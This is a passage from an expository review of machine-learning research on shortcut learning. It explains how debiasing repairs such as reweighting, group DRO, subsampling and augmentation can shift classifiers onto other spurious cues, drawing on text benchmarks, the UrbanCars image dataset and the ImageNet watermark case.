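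Product of experts gave similar results on the hardest tasks, with hidden-cue scores of 0.992 on Factorization and 1.000 on Commonsense Inference, but much less substitution on Sum Numbers (0.627) and Logical Inference (0.746). By contrast, confidence regularisation reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six tasks, including Commonsense Inference (from 0.727 to 0.652). But it also removed less of the targeted cue in that task, leaving it at 0.683, and lowered accuracy on Find Greater Number from 94.5% to 85.5%.

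### The role of task difficulty

Classifiers trained with either reweighting or product of experts followed the hidden cue almost completely when they could not learn the real task. On Factorization and Commonsense Inference, accuracy without cues never rose above chance, so the hidden cue was the only way left to reduce the loss once the targeted shortcut stopped being useful. On Find Greater Number, which the classifier had learned well, the hidden cue gained little.

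This matches the least-squares example, where the fence gained more weight than the animal's shape when shape was the noisier predictor. In Factorization, the relevant feature had no noise, since the sums determine the label exactly, but BERT did not learn to test the sums for divisibility.

Reweighting also produced strong substitution on Sum Numbers and Logical Inference, which the classifiers had learned, so difficulty does not explain everything. Difficulty also partly reflects a shortage of data, since Commonsense Inference had 2,080 training examples and Logical Inference had 20,000. In further experiments on Lexical Inference, Ravichander and colleagues mislabeled some training examples. As the share of wrong labels grew, classifiers debiased by reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden cue. Deleting all the examples that contained the targeted cue made classifiers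 rely even more on the hidden one.

They also tested reweighting on data where the token cue was the only shortcut, so the model had no second one to move to. Reliance on the cue again fell to about 0.5 in every task. The repair worked as intended on Find Greater Number, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy stayed at 50% on Factorization and went from 50.3% to 51.6% on Commonsense Inference, because the model cannot learn these tasks and can only guess without a shortcut. Even on learnable tasks, reweighting did not reliably help, and accuracy on Logical Inference fell from 99.9% to 90.0%.

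These experiments show that substitution can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. The tasks were largely synthetic, the main experiments had no wrong labels, and each dataset had at most two planted shortcuts, whereas a real dataset may have dozens that overlap. BERT is also from 2018. Ravichander and colleagues got largely similar results on the sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer model, but current language models can resolve the kind of pronoun that BERT could not, so different tasks would be too hard for them to learn.

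### Word overlap became easier to detect

An earlier paper, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), found what looks like the opposite of a successful repair. It studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the first sentence tends to imply the second when the second is made up of words from the first. A classifier that uses this overlap as a shortcut will wrongly infer "the judge thanked the lawyer" from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer". HANS, a separate test set, consists of pairs with this kind of overlap.

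Mendelson and Belinkov debiased BERT in eight ways and trained a linear probe to detect full word overlap from each model's internal activations. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the overlap labels without the activations divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means that the overlap is easier to extract from the activations.

A model trained normally on MNLI scored 38.9% on HANS pairs where the words overlap but the inference fails. Its compression, which is higher when a model encodes the shortcut more strongly, was 3.2. All eight debiased models relied on the shortcut less but encoded it more strongly, with accuracy between 53.2% and 75.3% and compression between 3.6 and 4.9. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of one debiasing method in steps, compression also rose.

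When the comparison was repeated for other shortcuts and datasets, gains in robustness and in compression were positively correlated in six of seven cases, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words in MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models, so the consistent direction is more informative than any single value.

A model can encode a feature more strongly without relying on it more, so Ravichander and colleagues measured predictions rather than using probes. For example, a classifier that checks who thanked whom whenever two sentences share the same words has to represent that overlap. The same information can be used to apply a shortcut or to correct for it. Mendelson and Belinkov also found models that came to encode negation words more strongly without becoming more robust.

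The HANS scores above are also incomplete, because they cover only pairs where the inference fails. A classifier that had switched to treating overlap as a sign that the inference fails would get them all right while relying on overlap as heavily as before. To rule this out, one also needs the classifier's accuracy on overlapping pairs where the inference holds.

### Collateral changes in social bias

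With larger language models, researchers have looked for side effects of a different kind. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, took ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to reduce one type of stereotype at a time: gender, race, religion or profession. They used four techniques:

- projecting a bias direction out of the activations at one layer near the end of the model
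- projecting it out at the last five layers
- editing a small part of the weights with a method called BiasEdit
- adding a prompt that tells the model to avoid the stereotype

After each intervention, they measured all four types with StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs a sentence about a person with a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. The overall score is higher when a model prefers meaningful continuations to unrelated ones and chooses the stereotype about half the time.

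The 160 interventions significantly improved the score for the targeted type of stereotype in only 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened the score for an untargeted type in 31.5% of measurements. Attempts to reduce racial stereotypes, for example, lowered the race score by an average of 1.7 points and the profession score by 3.2. BiasEdit made the model choose the targeted stereotype less often in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompts, 42.5% for projection at five layers and 35% for projection at one. But Chand and colleagues trained BiasEdit on StereoSet examples, which may have helped it on this benchmark.

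A lower overall score can mean more stereotyping or worse language modelling, and seven of the ten models became less coherent on average. The religion figures come from only 78 test items, so a few changed answers can move them a lot. Critics have also questioned whether StereoSet's items measure harmful stereotypes at all.

Even taken at face value, Chand and colleagues' results do not show substitution in the sense used here. In Ravichander and colleagues' tasks, two cues predicted the same label, and training increased reliance on one when the other stopped being useful, whereas Chand and colleagues measured answers to different questions. A model that stereotypes religions more after a gender intervention has not started using religion to answer questions about gender. Prompts and projections also leave the weights unchanged, so no training could have taught the model a replacement cue.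 Chand and colleagues suggest that the model represents gender, race, religion and profession in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others. Evidence of substitution would be, for instance, a model that no longer guesses a nurse's gender from the job but now guesses it from the nurse's hobbies.

### Searching for shortcuts before a repair

If the danger is a shortcut that nobody has noticed, one response is to look for more of them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search in four steps:

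1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A screening test checks the classifier on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. The pattern passes if the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
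4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another language model checks the result. The pattern counts as used if the rewriting reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points.

On MNLI, this process reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, including the already known patterns of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, used six. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. The test did not detect either model using it, but it included only 27 rewritten pairs and could easily have missed a real effect.

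The rewriting test shows whether a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether the pattern is a shortcut. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the search flagged mentions of race and religion, which should not make a comment toxic. It also flagged words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points, yet an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic. Suppressing every flagged pattern could therefore remove good evidence along with the shortcuts.

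Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to repair the classifiers. For the online comments, they retrained only BERT's final layer on data balanced across the patterns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers had obtained with hand-labelled groups. On MNLI, the same repair reduced the average effect of the patterns by 62%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Product of experts reduced the patterns' effect by 52% on average, with large differences between training runs. It raised overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% and kept accuracy above 97% on HANS pairs where the inference holds, so it had not just reversed the overlap shortcut.

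Ravuru and Srivastava measured the fall in reliance only for patterns their search had found, so they could not have detected a shift to a pattern it had missed. The hidden cues in Ravichander and colleagues' tasks are simple rules, which a search like this could in principle find. Topic and writing style are harder to express in a line of code, and Ravuru and Srivastava list them among the shortcuts their method misses.

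### Averaging over the cue instead of hiding it

Another way to avoid substitution is to correct the model's predictions without retraining it, as Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. For each new text, an editor produces one version for every value of the shortcut, such as a biography about a man and the same biography about a woman. The final answer is a weighted average of the model's predictions for these versions. This differs from Pope and Sydnor's remedy for regressions, which puts the average value of the cue into the model.

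The method works because of how a shortcut shifts a well-trained model's predictions. Assume that the shortcut and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. Then, for a model that must tell paralegals from attorneys:

odds of "paralegal" for a version = odds from the content alone × P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)

Suppose that 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys in the training data are women. The last factor is then 19 for a woman and 1/19 for a man. If the content alone makes "paralegal" 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1, the model gives "paralegal" a probability of 99% for the woman's version and 17% for the man's. The plain average of the two is 58%.

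The average is the same whichever gender the original text had, so the shortcut no longer affects the result. The average is too low, but it still ranks people correctly because stronger evidence in the content raises the prediction for both versions. To recover the right probability, each version needs a weight equal to the probability of that gender given the content. Here the weights are 0.77 for the woman and 0.23 for the man, which give a weighted average of 80%. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from how probable the language model finds each version of the text. If their checks suggest that the estimates are unreliable, they use equal weights instead.

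They tested the method on telling attorneys from paralegals in the *Bias in Bios* dataset, and on grading solutions to maths problems where the user adds an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". They fine-tuned six language models on data with a strong shortcut and tested them on data where the shortcut was reversed. The table gives the probability that a model rates a random correct solution as more likely to be correct than a random incorrect one, or a random paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than a random attorney. Chance is 0.5.

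| Task and what the fine-tuning predicted | No repair | Cue removed from the text | Equal average | Selected weights | Retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.659 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.662 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

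Without a repair, the models mostly followed the user's opinion and ranked wrong solutions above right ones. Averaging reversed this. It also raised the score from 0.113 to 0.609 for models that had not been fine-tuned on the maths task.

Removing the cue ranked examples about as well as an equal average did. The two methods differed mainly in how well their stated probabilities matched the facts, and which did better depended on the task. On maths, the average error in these probabilities was 0.31–0.37 with the opinion removed and about 0.15 with an equal average. On occupations, removing gender did better, with errors of 0.08–0.12 compared with 0.15–0.18 for the equal average.

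Averaging loses the benefit of the cue when the correlation still holds. On maths data where opinions matched the answers as they had in training, the unrepaired models scored 0.961 and the averaged ones 0.725. Averaging also requires someone to know the shortcut and have a way to edit it without changing anything else. Swapping one sentence of opinion for another is easy, but changing the gender in a biography took a language model and several checks. A second, unnoticed shortcut would appear unchanged in every version of the text and would still affect the average. But the model would not learn to rely on it more, because the repair leaves the weights frozen.

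## Car images with two misleading cues

Photographs allow the same kind of experiment that Ravichander and colleagues ran on text, with cues closer to those in real data. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to test whether standard repairs for image classifiers remove a shortcut or strengthen another one. The title refers to the arcade game in which another mole pops up each time the player knocks one down.

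### The dataset and its three gaps

Each UrbanCars image shows a car on a background, with a smaller object to its right. The model must classify the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The background can also be urban (an alley) or country (a forest road), as can the object (a stop sign or a cow, respectively).

In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues match in 90.25% of images, only the background misleads in 4.75%, only the object misleads in 4.75%, and both mislead in 0.25%, or about 20 images. All four combinations are equally common in the test set.

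Li and colleagues compute an overall accuracy that weights each combination by its share of the training data. They then measure how far accuracy falls below that figure on three kinds of image:

- The background gap is the drop on images where only the background misleads.
- The object gap is the drop on images where only the object misleads.
- The combined gap is the drop on images where both mislead.

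An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an overall accuracy of 97.6%. The gaps were 15.3 and 11.2 points when one cue misled, so it still classified most of those cars correctly. When both cues misled, the gap was 69.2 points and accuracy was only 28.4%. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the images with two misleading cues, and could stay about the same even if the other two gaps changed.

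### Four repairs that use shortcut labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. It does this by repeatedly shifting weight towards groups with high loss.

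Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. When trained to completion, the network classified every training image correctly, so no group had much loss left to reduce. Its worst-group accuracy on new images was 76.9%. Stopping early prevented this memorisation and raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, while ordinary training stopped early reached only 6.7%.

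Subsampling is a simpler method that discards images from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling and reweighting matched more elaborate methods. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation of why subsampling helps when data have heavy tails. In such data, groups of different sizes spread out unequally, which skews the boundary between the classes, and equalising their sizes restores the symmetry.

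Domain-independent training gives the network a separate final layer for each value of the shortcut. With background labels, one layer learns from images with urban backgrounds and the other from images with country backgrounds. Each layer trains on only one type of background, so it cannot use background type to tell cars apart.

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the right features but weights them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence for this on Waterbirds. A network trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but scored 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on those backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

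Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the trained network but replaced its final layer with one fitted to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 89.1% for subsampling. But Waterbirds has only one known shortcut, so this test could not detect a shift to a second one.

### Labels for one cue

Li and colleagues ran all four methods on UrbanCars, using labels for only one of the cues both to train and to decide when to stop. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means accuracy on those images was higher than overall accuracy.

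| Labels | Method | Overall accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
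| Object | Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Every method narrowed the gap for the labelled cue and widened the gap for the unlabelled one. Last-layer retraining changed both gaps the least.

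Subsampling leaves the unlabelled cue, the object, intact. Only 200 cars of each type have a misleading background, so balancing by car and background leaves 800 of the 8,000 images. The background no longer predicts the car in these images, but the object still matches it 95% of the time and is misleading in only about 40 images. Group DRO keeps all the images, but the object also matches the car in 95% of each group, so relying on it still lowers every group's average loss.

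The combined gap tells a different story, because it shrank in all eight repairs. Subtracting the gaps from overall accuracy shows what happened to each kind of image when group DRO used background labels:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Only background misleads | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Only object misleads | 86.5% | 69.1% |
| Both mislead | 29.3% | 39.5% |

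Group DRO raised accuracy on images with a misleading background, whether or not the object also misled, and lowered it on images where only the object misled. Average accuracy on the balanced test set was about 74.6% both before and after, so the repair moved errors between groups without reducing their total. Testing only on images where both cues mislead would have shown a ten-point improvement.

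### Lost support or new reliance

The object gap can widen even when the network relies on the object no more than before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a simple model, a logistic regression whose features are independent given the label. A feature that matches the label with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the score for the correct answer when it matches, and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't. The prediction is correct if the total is above zero.

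Suppose the car's shape matches its type 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20, and each shortcut matches 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.94. When only the object misleads, the score is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, so the model is right. Making the background uninformative removes its 2.94 and leaves −0.75 (after rounding), so the model is now wrong, even though the weight on the object has not changed. The background had been offsetting the object's error, and Alavi calls its removal a loss of accidental support.

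When both cues mislead, the same repair raises the score from −3.69 to −0.75, so the answer is still wrong but less confident. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. The model classifies every group correctly once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so a repair doesn't have to remove every shortcut.

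This matches the frozen model in the least-squares example, where the fence decided more cases after the grass was removed, although its weight stayed the same. It also suggests a better way to read the UrbanCars results, by averaging the drop in accuracy from a misleading object over images with right and wrong backgrounds. In the ordinary network, a misleading object lowered accuracy by 13 points when the background was right and 54 points when it was wrong, or 33 on average. After domain-independent training with background labels, it lowered accuracy by about 28 points in both cases. The object gap had more than doubled, but on average the object affected accuracy slightly less than before. The average drop was 41 points with group DRO, 38 with subsampling and 32 with last-layer retraining.

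Subsampling with object labels is a much clearer case of substitution. After it, a misleading background lowered accuracy by an average of 64 points, up from 37, and the object no longer made much difference. The network classified about 96% of cars correctly when the background matched the car's class and about 32% when it didn't, regardless of the object. Group DRO raised the average drop from 37 to 44 points, while the other two methods left it almost unchanged. These drops measure reliance only indirectly, because accuracy changes only when a prediction switches from one class to the other.

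Alavi found the predicted pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Replacing backgrounds at random during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

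The side effect was larger when there were more shortcuts. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight added cues, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where some but not all of the other four were misleading. The shortcuts were also harder to detect, because changing one cue rarely changed the predicted label when the others outweighed it. A search that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search that measured changes in the model's score found all eight.

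In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) found the side effect in only one direction. They represented UrbanCars images with features from a frozen copy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They took 256 pairs of images that differed only in one cue, projected out the directions in which the pairs' features differed most, and fitted a linear classifier to what was left.

| Pairs used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Worst group |
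|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background pairs | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 256 object pairs | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Removing the background lowered accuracy when the object was misleading, but removing the object raised it in both cases. Alavi's rule does not predict this. Perhaps the directions removed with the object also carried some information about the background.

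Learning one shortcut can also make a network rely less on another. *MiMu* (2025) compared networks trained on images with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. Networks trained with both did better on images with mixed-up backgrounds than networks trained with only the background shortcut, which suggests that they relied partly on the watermark instead of the background. Removing only the watermark from the data might increase reliance on the background.

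### Labels for both cues

When given labels for both cues, all four methods reduced all three gaps. But the gaps are misleading here because they also shrink when overall accuracy falls, so the table gives accuracies instead.

| Method | Overall | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
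| Domain-independent | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Only domain-independent training did better on all three kinds of misleading image, but it still lost 8.6 points overall. Subsampling reduced the background gap from 15.3 points to 4.7, but the resulting model classified far fewer cars correctly when the background was misleading. With two cues, the smallest group has only about ten images, so balancing all eight groups leaves about 80 images for training. This leaves the model with little bias toward either cue, but it discards most of the evidence about cars. Li and colleagues' own remedy, an ensemble of final layers, did better but also requires knowing both cues.

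Last-layer retraining did poorly partly because Li and colleagues fitted the new layer to a balanced subset of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that images the network has not seen before work much better. Alavi later repeated the experiment with 125 held-out images of each combination. Worst-group accuracy reached 86.9%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 20.0% for ordinary training.

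Even with good data, a new final layer can only use features the network has already learned. Alavi trained one network from scratch on images with four strong shortcuts, and it barely learned to tell cats from dogs. Retraining its last layer on images with randomised shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images reached about 71%.

The method also leaves the shortcut encoded in the rest of the network. *BiasFlow* (2026) argues more generally that high worst-group accuracy does not show that a network's internal features have become independent of the shortcut. If someone later fits another final layer to unbalanced data, that layer can still use the shortcut.

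### Guessing the labels

Most datasets have no shortcut labels, so several methods try to infer them from a network's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly and assumes that a shortcut misled it on the images it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with much more weight on those images. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) uses a briefly trained network to sort the images into groups, then applies group DRO.

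Li and colleagues tried both methods with a first network trained for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, and for two.

| Method | Epochs | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

One extra epoch of training reversed which gap widened. To find out why, Li and colleagues checked how often an ordinary network's predictions matched each cue on balanced images. After one epoch, they matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. The network therefore mostly misclassified images with a misleading background, and giving these images more weight fixed the background shortcut. After two epochs, the predictions matched the background and the object about equally often, at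 roughly 71%, and the network misclassified many more images with a misleading object.

This explains why the second epoch helped with the object. It does not fully explain why the background gap became worse than under ordinary training, since the two cues were about equally influential by then. When the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, JTT left all three gaps almost unchanged, presumably because the network had learned or memorised most of the exceptions.

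Li and colleagues used labels for both cues to choose when to stop these runs. Idrissi and colleagues had found that group labels matter most for this kind of model selection, but here the labels did not prevent the side effect. Methods that don't rely on a guess about shortcuts can also have this side effect. CutMix, a common training technique that pastes part of one image into another, reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but raised the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0.

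### Choosing the wrong groups

When a model does worse for one group, developers often balance the data across groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these devices were not equally common in men and women. Once they balanced the test data for the devices, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

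Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments. In each, a shortcut matched the label in 95% of examples from one group and 80% from the other, so an ordinary model's accuracy differed between the groups even though group membership did not itself predict the label. They applied group DRO, resampling, domain-independent training and a fourth method designed to make representations independent of the group, testing each with many ways of dividing the data.

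Dividing the data by the group with worse results made the model worse overall in 10 of 16 experiments and did not reliably help that group. The group's average accuracy was 70.5% without a repair and 69.4% when group DRO and resampling balanced the data by group. It rose to 77.9% when they balanced by label and shortcut, even though this ignored the group, and to 79.2% when they balanced by label, shortcut and group.

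This is because a method can only change the relative weight of the groups it receives. Each group had the same mixture of labels, and reweighting the groups left the shortcut just as predictive. Alloula and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how close each way of dividing the data could bring the training distribution to a balanced one. The divergence was originally 0.527. Dividing by group left it unchanged, dividing by label and shortcut reduced it to 0.113, and dividing by all three reduced it to zero. The divergence predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

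By the same measure, UrbanCars starts at a distance of 1.66. Balancing by car type and one cue halves this to 0.83, and balancing by car type and both cues reduces it to zero. But a single number for the whole dataset cannot show which images a partial repair will harm. Calculating it also requires labels for the cues, which developers lack when a shortcut is unknown.

### Penalties that favour the shortcut

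Penalizing large weights is another way to discourage reliance on shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studied models whose inputs were labelled valid concepts, unlabelled valid concepts and shortcuts. The model has no way to distinguish unlabelled valid concepts from shortcuts, so the basic penalties apply to both and exempt only the labelled concepts.

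When the shortcut was correlated only with labelled concepts, the penalties worked in a linear model because those concepts already contained the shortcut's information and were not penalized. When the shortcut was correlated with unlabelled valid concepts, the penalties increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, shows why. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two independent unlabelled concepts, and a shortcut happens to equal this sum in the training data. If all inputs are scaled to the same variance, the two concepts need a weight of 1 each, for a total of 2, while the shortcut needs a single weight of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the shortcut, even though both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

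The L2 penalty adds up squared weights, so it tends to spread weight across correlated inputs. Suppose the answer equals one valid concept, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that concept. Ordinary least squares gives the concept a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes these to about 0.73 and 0.23, so the penalty makes the model rely partly on the shortcut. Hong and colleagues present a proof that L2 never raises the weight on a shortcut, but their argument applies to certain combinations of inputs, not to each input separately. In their own experiment, L2 increased dependence on the shortcut.

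Stronger penalties can overcorrect. In a task where negation words served as a shortcut for contradiction, Hong and colleagues found that penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation also made the model worse at the task. A penalty based on each input's estimated causal effect did better, but only when the estimates were accurate, and accurate estimates require knowing fairly well which inputs are shortcuts. In a small neural network, the penalties did not work reliably even when the shortcut was correlated only with labelled concepts.

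## Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

Researchers planted two strong cues in UrbanCars, but ordinary photographs contain cues of many strengths, and nobody has a full list of them. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on ImageNet, a standard dataset for training and testing image models, with over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes. In UrbanCars, repairing one cue could double or triple the gap for the other. The side effects in ImageNet were usually much smaller, and some were too small to distinguish from chance.

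### The watermark on the cartons

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. The standard ResNet-50 network learned to use the watermark to identify cartons. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

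To test for the shortcut, Li and colleagues stamped a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. All the other models they tested, including versions of CLIP with no extra training on ImageNet, showed the same pattern, usually more weakly. At least one of the datasets used to train CLIP also contains watermarked cartons.

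The 26.7-point drop in accuracy probably overstates reliance on the shortcut, because the stamp also covers part of the picture. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, which suggests it assigned many of the newly misclassified images to other classes. Results with other stamps also suggest that overall accuracy can fall for reasons other than the shortcut. The English word "shortcut" lowered overall accuracy by 6.4 points but raised carton accuracy by only 8, while a Japanese stamp lowered overall accuracy by 2.7 points and raised carton accuracy by 18. The rise in carton accuracy (the "carton effect" below) measures the shortcut more directly, but it is based on very few images.

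### Repairs aimed at one cue

Li and colleagues also measured reliance on texture and background. They used two texture gaps. The first is the drop in accuracy on photographs that software has repainted in the style of a painting, which keeps the shapes but changes the textures. The second is the drop on artistic renditions of the same object classes. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when an object is placed on a background from a random class instead of one from the object's own class.

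They then tried targeted augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images so that a chosen cue no longer predicts the class as well. They froze ResNet-50 and retrained its final layer on the original images together with one of three kinds of copy:

- images with random characters stamped on them, in random sizes and positions
- images repainted in other styles
- objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes

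The table gives the results, with all gaps and the carton effect in percentage points.

| Copies added | Overall accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton effect | Texture gap, repainted | Texture gap, renditions | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Repainted images | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
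| New backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |

Training against texture narrowed the first texture gap from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while the carton effect rose from 30 to 36. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the watermark, and their explanation is plausible. Repainting a carton leaves the watermark's characters visible and sometimes makes them stand out more. Changing the background also leaves them visible, because they lie over the box.

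But ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a six-point change is only three images. Even if three images changed in one direction and none in the other, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. The carton effect is a difference between two accuracies, so it would rise just as much if the repaired network recognised three fewer cartons without the stamp. Retraining the final layer without any repair had also lowered the effect from 40 to 30 points, a change of five images.

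Seven of nine more general methods also raised the carton effect, by 2 to 8 points. This adds only limited support, because all these comparisons use the same 50 images and the same baseline of 30. Li and colleagues averaged their UrbanCars results over six training runs but mention no repeated runs for ImageNet.

The direct watermark repair cut the watermark gap from 25.4 to 5.8 points and more than halved the carton effect, while the texture and background gaps moved by less than 0.2 points. One likely reason is that the watermark helped with only one class in a thousand, so losing it left the network little to compensate for. Texture and background can help with every class. Even so, the background repair slightly narrowed both texture gaps, whereas substitution would have widened them.

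A more drastic texture repair had larger side effects. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on repainted images had a texture gap of 4.3 points, compared with 69.0 for the ordinary network. Its carton effect was larger (52 versus 40), as was its background gap (7.8 versus 5.5 points). These increases are consistent with the model substituting other shortcuts for texture, but its watermark gap over all classes was smaller (17.3 versus 26.6 points). Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, so part of the result is overcorrection.

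Targeted augmentation can also cause substitution if the edits damage the object. Alavi tested this on the bird photographs with a background and a watermark cue. Replacing the backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edited images also showed a bird of the wrong class but kept the old label, accuracy fell to 63.4%. Such images make the bird seem less predictive of the label, while the watermark stays as predictive as before. Accuracy fell less when the edits also randomised the watermark.

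### Models with different pretraining

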